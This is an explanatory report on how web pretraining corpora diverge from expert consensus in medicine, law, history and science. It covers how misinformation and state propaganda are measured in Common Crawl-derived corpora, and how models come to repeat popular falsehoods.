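# Where Web Text Departs from Expert Consensus, by Domain, and What Language Models Learn from It

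## What does it mean for web text to disagree with experts?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a huge body of text called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the public web. The result is a base model. Developers then use post-training to change how it answers, and the public mostly uses the resulting assistant.

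The web holds a great deal of correct information, but people also use it to sell remedies, repeat half-remembered history and explain the law to one another. On some subjects, most pages give a different account from the one most qualified specialists accept. A model can learn the popular account and give it as an answer, an error researchers call an imitative falsehood.

Researchers have traced the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis from web text to a model's answer. Sellers offer magnetic bracelets and wraps for painful joints, although controlled trials have not reliably shown a benefit. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) included the claim in a list of twelve disputed or debunked medical associations. They searched Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for documents that mention both magnet therapy and arthritis.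 The language model GPT-4o classified a sample of these as supporting the claim, rejecting it or doing neither. Among the documents that took a side, 66% supported the claim in Dolma, compared with 95% in C4, an older and smaller corpus.

Across all twelve claims, the supporting pages in Dolma came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from peer-reviewed research. Jia and colleagues questioned three models with openly documented corpora, and none of their answers contradicted the claim that magnets work for arthritis.

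An estimated 330 documents in all of Dolma support the claim, so it is rare in the corpus, and the imbalance exists only among the few documents that discuss it. The researchers also didn't remove those pages and retrain a model, so the link between the pages and the model's answers is only a correlation.

### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Most developers who publish their sources start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, makes a pass about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's pass collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), and 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new.

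The organisation knows of far more addresses than it can visit, so it chooses among them using a score called harmonic centrality. Baack describes this method in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, having interviewed the organisation's director and main crawl engineer in 2023. A site's score rises with the number of other sites that link to it, directly or through intermediaries. For a site x, the score is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. For example, if ten sites link to a site directly and twenty more reach it in two steps, it scores 10 + 20/2 = 20. Sites with high scores are more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler takes more of their pages.

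A link adds to the score whether the linking page recommends its target or ridicules it, so the rule measures prominence, not accuracy. It also doesn't track what developers look for. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from within Common Crawl, compared how much of each host the crawler had fetched with the share of that host's pages that passed a quality filter, and found a correlation close to zero (−0.08) across 5.65 million hosts. "Quality" there means a page's predicted usefulness for training, not its accuracy.

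The archive is therefore not a representative sample of the web, and the staff Baack interviewed reject the common description of it as a copy of the internet. The crawler takes only some pages from each site, and most of the text is English. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, and large platforms such as Facebook have long blocked the crawler.

News publishers have also begun to block crawlers, which could directly affect the accuracy of the text collected. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, in which site owners list what crawlers may fetch, for 3,369 news sites that a rating organisation considers reliable and 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. By May 2025, 48% of the reliable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites.

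How much this has skewed actual corpora is unknown, because the study did not look at training data. Developers also use years of older crawls, made before most of the bans. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by The Atlantic found millions of articles from major news organisations in the archive, many normally paywalled.

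Model developers clean the raw archive before training on it because it is full of menus, spam and duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this cleaning in unusual detail. The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult addresses, pages of extreme length, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

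A classifier then scored each remaining page. Its developers had trained it to tell ordinary web text from good examples, which were chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score means a page resembles a clear, helpful answer, and a fluent page claiming that magnets soothe arthritis might well get one. None of these steps checks whether a statement is correct. The Olmo team adapted its rules from an earlier pipeline called DCLM, and *CORTEX* (2026), which compares five such pipelines, lists both DCLM and C4 as not assessing factual accuracy.

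Filtering choices also carry over to new models when developers reuse filtered corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small open model trained on a mix that is about 80% web text, reused existing filtered corpora and relied on the quality checks already applied to them.

Cleaning changes how often a claim appears. Deduplication reduces an article that five hundred sites have copied word for word to one document, while the final Olmo mix can include the best-scoring pages up to seven times. A researcher may therefore get three different counts of the same claim from the raw crawl, the deduplicated pool and the final mix. That final mix was 76% web pages and 14% academic documents by volume of text, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%.

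For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can make such a count. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviews the training-data summaries that European Union law now requires. Most companies name Common Crawl without giving the version, and none lists the sites it crawled itself.

### Belief, text and answers

It is easy to confuse the share of people who believe a claim, the share of documents that assert it, and the share of a model's answers that repeat it. The table gives all three for two claims, using only invented figures.

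| | Swallowed cherry stones cause appendicitis | A certain moss tea cures migraine |
|---|---|---|
| People who believe it | 600 of 1,000 asked (60%) | 20 of 1,000 asked (2%) |
| Documents that assert it | 30 of the 200 that mention it (15%) | 45 of the 50 that mention it (90%) |
| Model answers that repeat it | 5 of 100 (5%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Most pages about the cherry stone warning reject it. People who grew up with the warning rarely have a reason to write it down, but doctors and fact-checkers write about it because so many people believe it. Hardly anyone has heard of the moss tea. The people who write about it are the people who sell it, and no specialist has answered them. A survey of beliefs would rank the cherry stones as the greater problem, but a model trained on these documents would be wrong about the tea more often.

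The bottom row also depends on the question's wording. If the researchers had asked "How do cherry stones cause appendicitis?" instead of "Do cherry stones cause appendicitis?", the model might have accepted the claim in 40 of 100 answers, because the first question assumes it is true.

Jia and colleagues found that only 4% of the C4 documents that took a side on whether vaccines contain microchips supported the claim, an estimated one document. Every model they tested answered no when asked whether there was any evidence for it. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Flan T5, a model built on C4, produced a technical-sounding explanation. So did Alpaca, which is built on a corpus where 10% of the documents that took a side supported the claim.

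A model can give a false answer that appears in none of its training documents. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traces models' errors back to their training text, allows for cases where the corpus contains neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one and the model has overgeneralised. It also allows for a corpus that contains both, such as news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya.

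The distinction matters in practice because the evidence is uneven. Researchers have counted documents for a handful of medical claims. For law, history and most of science, the evidence is largely surveys of the public and tests of models, and neither measures how often a claim appears in web text.

### Kinds of departure

Web text can disagree with expert opinion in several ways, and each shows up differently in the text. A misconception is a false belief that many people hold in much the same form, such as the idea that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Its wording hardly varies, so it is comparatively easy to search for.

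A folk belief comes from everyday experience, custom or a sense of fairness, and it may be true. The saying that a red sky at night promises good weather works fairly well where weather usually arrives from the west. The belief that cold air gives people colds has much weaker support. Folk beliefs often go unstated. Someone who writes on a forum that a landlord "can't do that" is relying on a view of the law that a keyword search will miss.

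An outdated claim is one that experts once accepted. Doctors used to blame stomach ulcers chiefly on stress and diet, until research in the 1980s traced most of them to a bacterium. The older account still appears in textbooks, hospital leaflets and newspaper archives. A filter that favours reputable sources would keep such pages, and nothing in their style shows that they are outdated.

Someone gains when a deliberately promoted falsehood spreads. Jia and colleagues' list includes MMS, a bleaching agent that promoters have sold as a treatment for autism. Promoters can publish the same message on many sites, so the number of pages may reflect their effort more than the number of people they have convinced.

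Claims also move between these groups. Belief in the supposed link between vaccines and autism spread in large part because of a 1998 paper in a leading medical journal, which later retracted it. Campaigners promoted the claim, and many people now repeat it in good faith.

### How experts settle a question

Judging whether web text departs from expert consensus requires knowing what the experts believe, and each field establishes that in its own way. Medicine relies mainly on systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. In a systematic review, researchers set a question in advance, search for every study that bears on it, judge how well each was done and, where the studies are similar enough, combine the results. A guideline panel turns such reviews into recommendations and usually states how certain the evidence is.

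When researchers sort claims into true and false, they tend to lose sight of how strong the evidence against each claim is. Very large studies have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and found none. The case against magnets for arthritis is weaker, because it rests on a lack of good evidence that they help. Both claims are on the same list of "disputed or debunked" associations, but a page that calls magnets promising is less clearly wrong than one that blames vaccines for autism.

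Law works differently because a rule's authority comes from statutes, regulations and the decisions of higher courts, not from a majority of lawyers. That authority applies only within a jurisdiction. A couple in Texas can become legally married without a ceremony if they agree to be married, live together there and present themselves as married, but a couple in England cannot. Whether the sentence "you can be married without a wedding" is true therefore depends on the place, which web pages often leave out. Sometimes there is no answer even when the place is given, as when two American appeals courts read the same federal statute in opposite ways and the Supreme Court has not yet chosen between them.

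Historians reach agreement slowly, through archival work, specialist books and other historians' reviews of those books, rather than through a panel or a supreme court. A newcomer can learn what they agree on by reading the historiography, the literature on how historians have treated a question. Historians agree firmly on many points of fact, such as that educated Europeans in the Middle Ages knew the Earth was round. They often agree much less about causes and motives.

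In the natural and social sciences, the main evidence of expert consensus comes from review articles and the reports of national academies. For a few contested subjects, especially climate change, researchers have also surveyed scientists directly. A survey shows how opinion divides, but the result depends on who counts as an expert and who replies. It can also reveal that experts have no consensus, as in quantum mechanics, where physicists agree on the equations but remain split over what they mean.

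Expert consensus also changes over time. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. A trial published in 2015 found that feeding peanut early sharply reduced peanut allergy, and official US advice now favours early feeding for these infants. A parenting page from 2005 that repeated the old advice was sound at the time but is now outdated. Anyone who labels documents therefore has to choose a date for the expert view as well as a source.

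When specialists are divided on a question, a page that takes either side contradicts no consensus and shouldn't be called an error. For example, historians disagree over whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about Japan's surrender in 1945. A model trained on pages arguing for each view can still err by presenting one of them as settled.

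## How is disagreement counted in a training corpus?

Researchers measure disagreement with experts either claim by claim or source by source. In a claim-level count, they pick one statement, such as "vaccines cause autism", find the documents that discuss it and work out how many support it. This gives the balance of text on one question, but researchers have to run a new search for each claim. In a source-level count, they start from a list of websites already rated, such as news outlets under state control, and measure how much of the corpus comes from those sites. This method can cover millions of pages at once, though it doesn't show whether any particular page is wrong.

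### Counting documents for and against a claim

Jia and colleagues studied twelve medical claims using a method that would work for many other subjects. They reduced each claim to a pair of keywords, such as "fluoride" and "cancer" for the claim that fluoridated drinking water raises the risk of cancer.

They then searched each corpus for every document containing both keywords. Many of these documents are unrelated to the claim. A hospital page may contain both words because doctors use a form of sodium fluoride in scans for cancer in the bones, and a page of health news may contain them in separate stories. To reduce these false matches, the researchers kept only documents in which the keywords appear within 200 characters of each other, about two or three lines of print. They collected up to 100 of these for each claim.

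GPT-4o then labelled the stance of each document, and the support ratio uses only the documents that took a side:

support ratio = supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing)

To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus support the claim, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

supporting documents = (share of labelled documents that support the claim) × (share of scanned documents with the keywords close together) × (all documents containing both keywords)

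Suppose 20,000 documents contain both keywords. A researcher scans 250 of them and finds the keywords close together in 100 (40%). The classifier labels 24 of those 100 as supporting, 36 as opposing and 40 as undecided. The support ratio is 24 ÷ (24 + 36), or 40%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.24 × 0.40 × 20,000 = 1,920. The undecided documents lower this estimate but don't affect the ratio.

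This procedure misses some relevant pages. A shop may sell magnets for "sore knees" without using the word "arthritis", or name the product in a heading and the disease several paragraphs later. The ratio will be wrong if the missed pages divide differently from the pages found. They may, because sellers and doctors often use different words, and a search for the medical term could find a larger share of the doctors' pages.

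Random sampling avoids the problem of choosing keywords. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew about 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and about 200,000 from each of several other corpora. They used language models to pick out the political documents and label their stance on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Their score for an issue is (S − O) ÷ (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number opposing. This rescales the support ratio to run from −1 to 1, so a ratio of 50% becomes 0 and a ratio of 31% becomes −0.38.

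Random sampling works for politics because political text is common. About 6% of the Dolma 3 sample leaned left or right. Sampling would fail for a rare claim like the one about magnets and arthritis, for which Jia and colleagues estimated 330 supporting documents in a corpus of billions. A random sample of half a million documents would most likely contain none of them, so counting rare claims has to start with a search.

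### Searching trillions of words

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes the search tool that Jia and colleagues used. The tool relies on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. To find pages about magnets and arthritis, it takes the list for each word and keeps the documents that appear on both. It covers ten corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. A companion program scans a whole corpus and tallies features such as document lengths, websites and exact duplicates.

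An index of this kind needs a server, and Jia and colleagues had to leave RedPajama out of some analyses because its server went offline while they were working.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster tool for counting exact phrases. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All the places where "magnets cure arthritis" begins are therefore next to one another in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, then calculates the count from their positions. With 1.4 trillion positions, each search takes about 40 halvings. On RedPajama, the program counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

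Infini-gram can also return the documents that match a combination of phrases, such as (magnet therapy OR magnetic bracelet) AND (arthritis OR joint pain). Its creators indexed four open corpora, Dolma, RedPajama, C4 and The Pile, which together contain five trillion tokens.

A suffix array takes up several times as much disk space as the text it indexes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed structure from genetics research that takes up less than half the space of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including the Common Crawl releases of January to March 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. They estimate that indexing the full Common Crawl archive would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours with 1,500 machines. A well-funded laboratory can now afford to search the raw crawl.

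Phrase counts are fast, but they can't replace stance labels. An article headed "Do vaccines cause autism? No" contains the words "vaccines cause autism", so a simple count would count it as supporting that claim.

### Twelve medical claims in three corpora

The table lists Jia and colleagues' results in order of support ratio in Dolma. MMS is the bleaching agent already mentioned. Gerson therapy is a regime of juices, supplements and coffee enemas, and chelation removes heavy metals from the body.

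| Claim | Ratio in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) | Ratio in C4 | Ratio in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
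| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Masks reduce the wearer's oxygen | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

In Dolma, supporters outnumber opponents for only three of the twelve claims. Some of the most notorious claims have low ratios of supporters to opponents, probably because journalists and doctors wrote so many rebuttals. They have written fewer about magnets and Gerson therapy.

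Ranking by the number of supporting documents gives a very different order. Vaccines and autism come first by a wide margin, with 46,000 supporting documents, but the corpus contains more than twice as many opposing ones. Magnets and microchips each have an estimated 330 supporting documents in Dolma, but the ratios imply about 170 opposing documents for magnets and roughly 8,000 for microchips.

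Several of the C4 figures are based on very little text. The 58% for MMS corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents. C4 also predates the pandemic, so it contains nothing about COVID. Most of its pages on masks and oxygen were about unrelated things such as spa treatments, so the 0% in that row shouldn't count as evidence that C4 was accurate about masks.

Jia and colleagues also tried the method on a true claim, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side disputed the claim, which the researchers attribute to people describing their own experiences. Since accurate claims can also fall short of a 100% support ratio, it would help to know the usual ratio for well-established medical facts before deciding whether 20% or 30% is high for a false claim.

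The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the supporting pages by source into nine types, based on each page's web address and first 5,000 characters. Shops, blogs and news sites were the most common, although Dolma contains many research papers. When the same researchers traced clinical abbreviations such as HTN (hypertension), research publications were the largest source, accounting for a median of 46% of the relevant pages for one set of abbreviations and 33% for another.

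### Did the models' answers follow the counts?

Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models (Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct) two questions about each claim. One was direct ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?"), and the other was presupposing, meaning it took the claim for granted ("How does X cause Y?"). One of the researchers read the answers and classified each as denying the claim, neutral or supporting it.

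| | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing question | 54% | 13% | 31% |

Each row covers 48 answers (four models, twelve claims), so supportive answers rose from about five to about fifteen. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, supporting the claim in 17% of their answers after a direct question and 27% after a presupposing one. The direct question may also have made the models look more reliable than they are, since a patient is more likely to ask whether magnets help than whether there is "any evidence", a wording that invites doubt.

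When the researchers asked directly, all four general-purpose models answered that there was no reliable evidence for chelation as a cancer treatment. When the researchers asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan T5 answered that doctors use it for that purpose. Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 suggested a benefit in their explanations before mentioning the lack of evidence. The support ratio for this claim was 0% in RedPajama, the corpus the researchers matched with Alpaca.

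To compare the answers with the corpora, the researchers gave each denial 0 points, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2, then added the points from both questions to give each claim a score from 0 to 4 for each model. They compared these scores with the support ratio and the estimated number of supporting documents using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.28 for the ratio and −0.20 for the document count.

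The answers followed the ratio more closely than the count, but both correlations are weak. With only twelve claims, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also split the claims in half by ratio. OLMo's average score was 0.33 for the six claims with the lowest ratios and 0.67 for the six with the highest. That is a total difference of two points over six claims, which a single answer could produce by changing from denial to support. Alpaca's average rose more, from 0.5 to 1.5.

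A link between the ratio and the answers is plausible, because a model trained on 330 pages for a claim and 8,000 against it has learned from far more examples of the rebuttal, but twelve hand-picked claims can't establish it. The three models with documented corpora are also small and old by current standards, and RedPajama is only an open reconstruction of the training data for LLaMA, the model Alpaca is based on.

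Ceron and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.88, between the stance of training text on eight political issues and the stance of the models trained on it. Those issues are broad matters of opinion, and a corpus contains far more text about them than about chelation. Like the medical result, this correlation does not show that the training text caused the models' stance.

### How much error does a ratio carry?

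The 31% for vaccines and autism in Dolma comes from a sample of at most 100 documents, so another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a random sample of n documents is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With p = 0.31 and n = 100, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

The real margin of error is wider, because the ratio leaves out undecided documents. Jia and colleagues found that a substantial fraction were undecided, many of them low-quality pages such as long lists of terms. If 40 of the 100 were undecided, the ratio would be based on only 60 documents and the margin would grow to about 12 points. The estimated total of 46,000 is even less certain. Under the same assumption, about 19 of the 100 documents support the claim, and sampling error alone would give a range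 of roughly 27,000 to 65,000.

These calculations assume a random sample. The first 100 results from a search engine that puts the best matches at the top may over-represent one kind of page, and the formula can't be used to detect that bias.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of truly supporting documents that it labels as supporting, and its specificity is the share of truly opposing documents that it labels as opposing. Suppose that both are 90%. If the true support ratio is p, the classifier correctly labels 0.9p as supporting and wrongly adds a tenth of the opposing documents, 0.1(1 − p). The observed ratio is then 0.1 + 0.8p. Solving for p gives the general correction:

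true ratio = (observed ratio + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For vaccines and autism, the corrected ratio is (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or about 26%. Dividing by 0.80 also widens the margin of error, from 9 points to 11 with 100 documents and from 12 to 15 with 60. For magnets and arthritis, the same correction raises the ratio from 66% to 70%.

For vaccines and microchips, the formula gives (0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, which is negative. Even if no document supported the claim, a classifier with 90% specificity would label about 10% of the opposing documents as supporting, so an observed 4% can't be distinguished from zero. It also suggests that the classifier made fewer mistakes on this claim than the example assumes, perhaps because pages that ridicule the idea are easy to recognise.

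Even if none of 60 sampled documents supports a claim, the true share of supporting documents could be as high as about 5%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 4% and 66% in the table, but the differences between 29%, 30% and 31% are too small to rank those claims.

The 90% figures are assumptions. Jia and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human annotators on a separate task, grading answers about abbreviations, and found 98% agreement on 50 examples. They report no such check for the stance labels. A proper correction requires people to label a sample of the same documents by hand.

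Ceron and colleagues did this with 200 documents from Dolma. Their classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average precision (the share of its labels that were correct) of 77% and an average recall (sensitivity) of 88%. Precision ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection. Agreement between the two human annotators averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

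It is probably easier to tell whether a page says that magnets relieve arthritis than to judge its attitude to financial policy, so medical labels may be more accurate. Even so, a general-purpose model may not be the best labeller. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied how Reddit users respond to three claims fact-checked by PolitiFact, and found that classifiers trained for the task outperformed large language models given only instructions.

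### Duplicates, quotations and satire

Copied pages can greatly change the measured share of documents that support a claim. In a hypothetical corpus, 30 documents support a claim and 30 oppose it. The opposing documents all differ, but 21 of the supporting ones are copies of a single advertisement. The share in support is 50% if every copy counts and 25% if each distinct text counts once (10 of 40).

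Both figures can be useful. The 50% describes the text a model would be trained on without further cleaning, which includes the advertisement 21 times. The 25% is closer to the share of writers who supported the claim. Copies also make the sampling error larger than the formula gives, because 21 copies of one text give no more information about other authors' views than one copy does.

Copying on this scale is realistic. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates of others in the corpus. Jia and colleagues noted the many duplicates they found and suggested, but didn't test, that counting unique documents might match the models' behaviour better.

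Pages that quote a claim are harder to classify. A debunking article usually repeats the claim in its headline and text before rejecting it. A news report may quote a campaigner at length without taking a side, and a forum thread may contain both the claim and a reply that corrects it. A classifier has to give each page a single label. The support ratio then counts a thread with one passing remark the same as a long sales page, although the sales page adds much more supporting text to the training data.

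A classifier can mistake satire for a sincere claim because satire presents false statements as if they were true. This matters most for claims with few real supporters. If three or four of 100 documents were joke articles about microchips, they could account for the whole 4%. It also isn't clear that such an article should count as harmless, since a model learning to predict its words gets no label marking it as a joke.

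A list of known satirical sites would catch some of these pages. *CRED-1* (2026) combines two public lists of questionable websites, one of which has a separate category for satire, into a single list of 2,672 domains. When the two lists disagree about a site, the combined list keeps the less credible label, so a satirical site could lose its satire label if the other list rates it as a source of poor reporting.

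### Counting by source

A source-level count matches each document's web address against a list of rated sites. The method needs no keywords or judgement about stance, so it works for a whole corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used it in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* to measure state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

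The ratings come from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. A search for the outlets' pages in FineWeb, a large family of cleaned corpora made from Common Crawl, found 118 million articles in 114 languages. State media supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025.

Within that small share, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after late 2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets fell far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking crawlers. Their explanation fits the robots.txt survey described earlier, and the page counts add evidence from an actual corpus, although only for state media.

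State media makes up a much larger share of web text in some languages than in English. In FineWeb, it supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, more than half of them from controlled outlets. The share was 7.8% for Belarusian and 7.7% for Norwegian Nynorsk, but all of the Nynorsk pages in that share came from independent broadcasters.

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although ratings change over time. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled, so Voice of America articles from 2015 count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%, so the share rises under either set of ratings, but the figures differ. Duplicates also affect the counts. Removing them across the whole collection would reduce the 118 million articles to 58 million.

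Most websites have no credibility rating. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of the links between sites in Common Crawl, each covering 45 to 51 million domains. They found expert credibility scores for 11,520 domains, mostly news outlets. Even if a map included every rated domain, only about one in 4,000 of its domains would have a score.

To fill the gap, Kondrup and colleagues trained a model to predict a site's score from its text, its links and how these change over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. A second model, which sorted sites into credible and not credible, was right 85% of the time. But fewer than 9,000 of its 662,575 labelled domains came from misinformation ratings or crowd-sourced lists. The rest came from lists for detecting phishing and malware, so the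 result mainly shows that the model can spot fraudulent sites. It would probably classify a shop that sells magnetic bracelets as credible if the shop delivered its orders on time.

Even perfect ratings would apply to whole sites rather than individual statements. RT publishes accurate football scores, and a respected hospital may still have an old leaflet that blames ulcers on stress. Counting by source is most informative for subjects where a group of outlets pushes a consistent line, such as a government's account of a war.

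### Does presence in a crawl show that a model trained on a page?

In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, which traces state-linked propaganda through Common Crawl and into a model. It focuses mainly on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to republish Russian propaganda in huge quantities.

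The researchers took page addresses from the network's site map, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers, and looked for them in Common Crawl. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site had been growing even faster, and the researchers think the crawler began to give it higher priority. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up about one page in 50,000.

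DFRLab tested whether such material reaches models by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest, word for word. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so the researchers had to test older material.

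The results varied widely:

- Common Crawl had archived a January 2023 article from RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced it almost exactly.
- A site called Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 archived pages from 2023. The researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its content.
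- Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, were in the archive as empty shells. Their articles load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The model did reproduce press releases from Glassbridge sites, which were ordinary web text.

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers discard most of the archive before training. Meta, for example, filters its data and does not publish the filtered version.

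A successful completion is stronger evidence, especially for a whole article, since a model is very unlikely to produce hundreds of matching words by chance. But it doesn't show that the model learned the article from RT, because other sites may have copied or quoted it.

Short completions are weaker evidence that a model was trained on a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and looked for 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models, which could still complete about 40% of the passages. In some cases near-copies or shorter fragments remained in the data, and in others the passage followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue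 without having seen it. When they used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Boilerplate adds to the difficulty, because a model's ability to complete it is very weak evidence of which documents the model was trained on. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo and found that many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and similar standard text.

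A failed completion doesn't show that a page was absent from the training data, because models memorise only some of their training text word for word. Meta may have filtered out Reliable Russian News, or the model may have trained on it without retaining whole sentences. The model could still have learned the site's claims from many differently worded articles. A model that can recite the RT article also won't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about biological laboratories. DFRLab's evidence shows only that some state-linked text reached one model, which is narrower than its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data.

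When a developer publishes the training corpus, as OLMo's did, researchers can look up the page instead of using the completion test. They can then count its copies and question the model about the claim.

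## How does an error in the corpus become an answer from the model?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the passage. Over trillions of tokens, the program adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

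Suppose that 100 web pages explain why a bull charges at a matador's cape. Seventy give the cape's red colour as the reason, and 30 give its movement, which is correct. If the model assigns "colour" a probability of p and "movement" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 90%, its average penalty would be 1.64, so further training would push it back towards the popular error.

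The way a program chooses answers from the model can make the error even more common. If it picks each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, about 70 answers in 100 will give the colour as the cause, but all 100 will if it always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. The wording of the explanation varies across real pages, so a model's probabilities only roughly match the proportions in its corpus.

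In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for an error that a model copies in this way, as opposed to one that comes from learning the text badly. As an example of the second kind, they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to multiply 1,241 by 123, and it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned more from its training text would make fewer mistakes like this but would repeat the claim about bulls more reliably.

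### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to provoke imitative falsehoods. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, to which GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong. The researchers tested an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. A separate score recorded whether the answer was informative.

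The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. The human was one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so part of the gap may come from being able to look things up.

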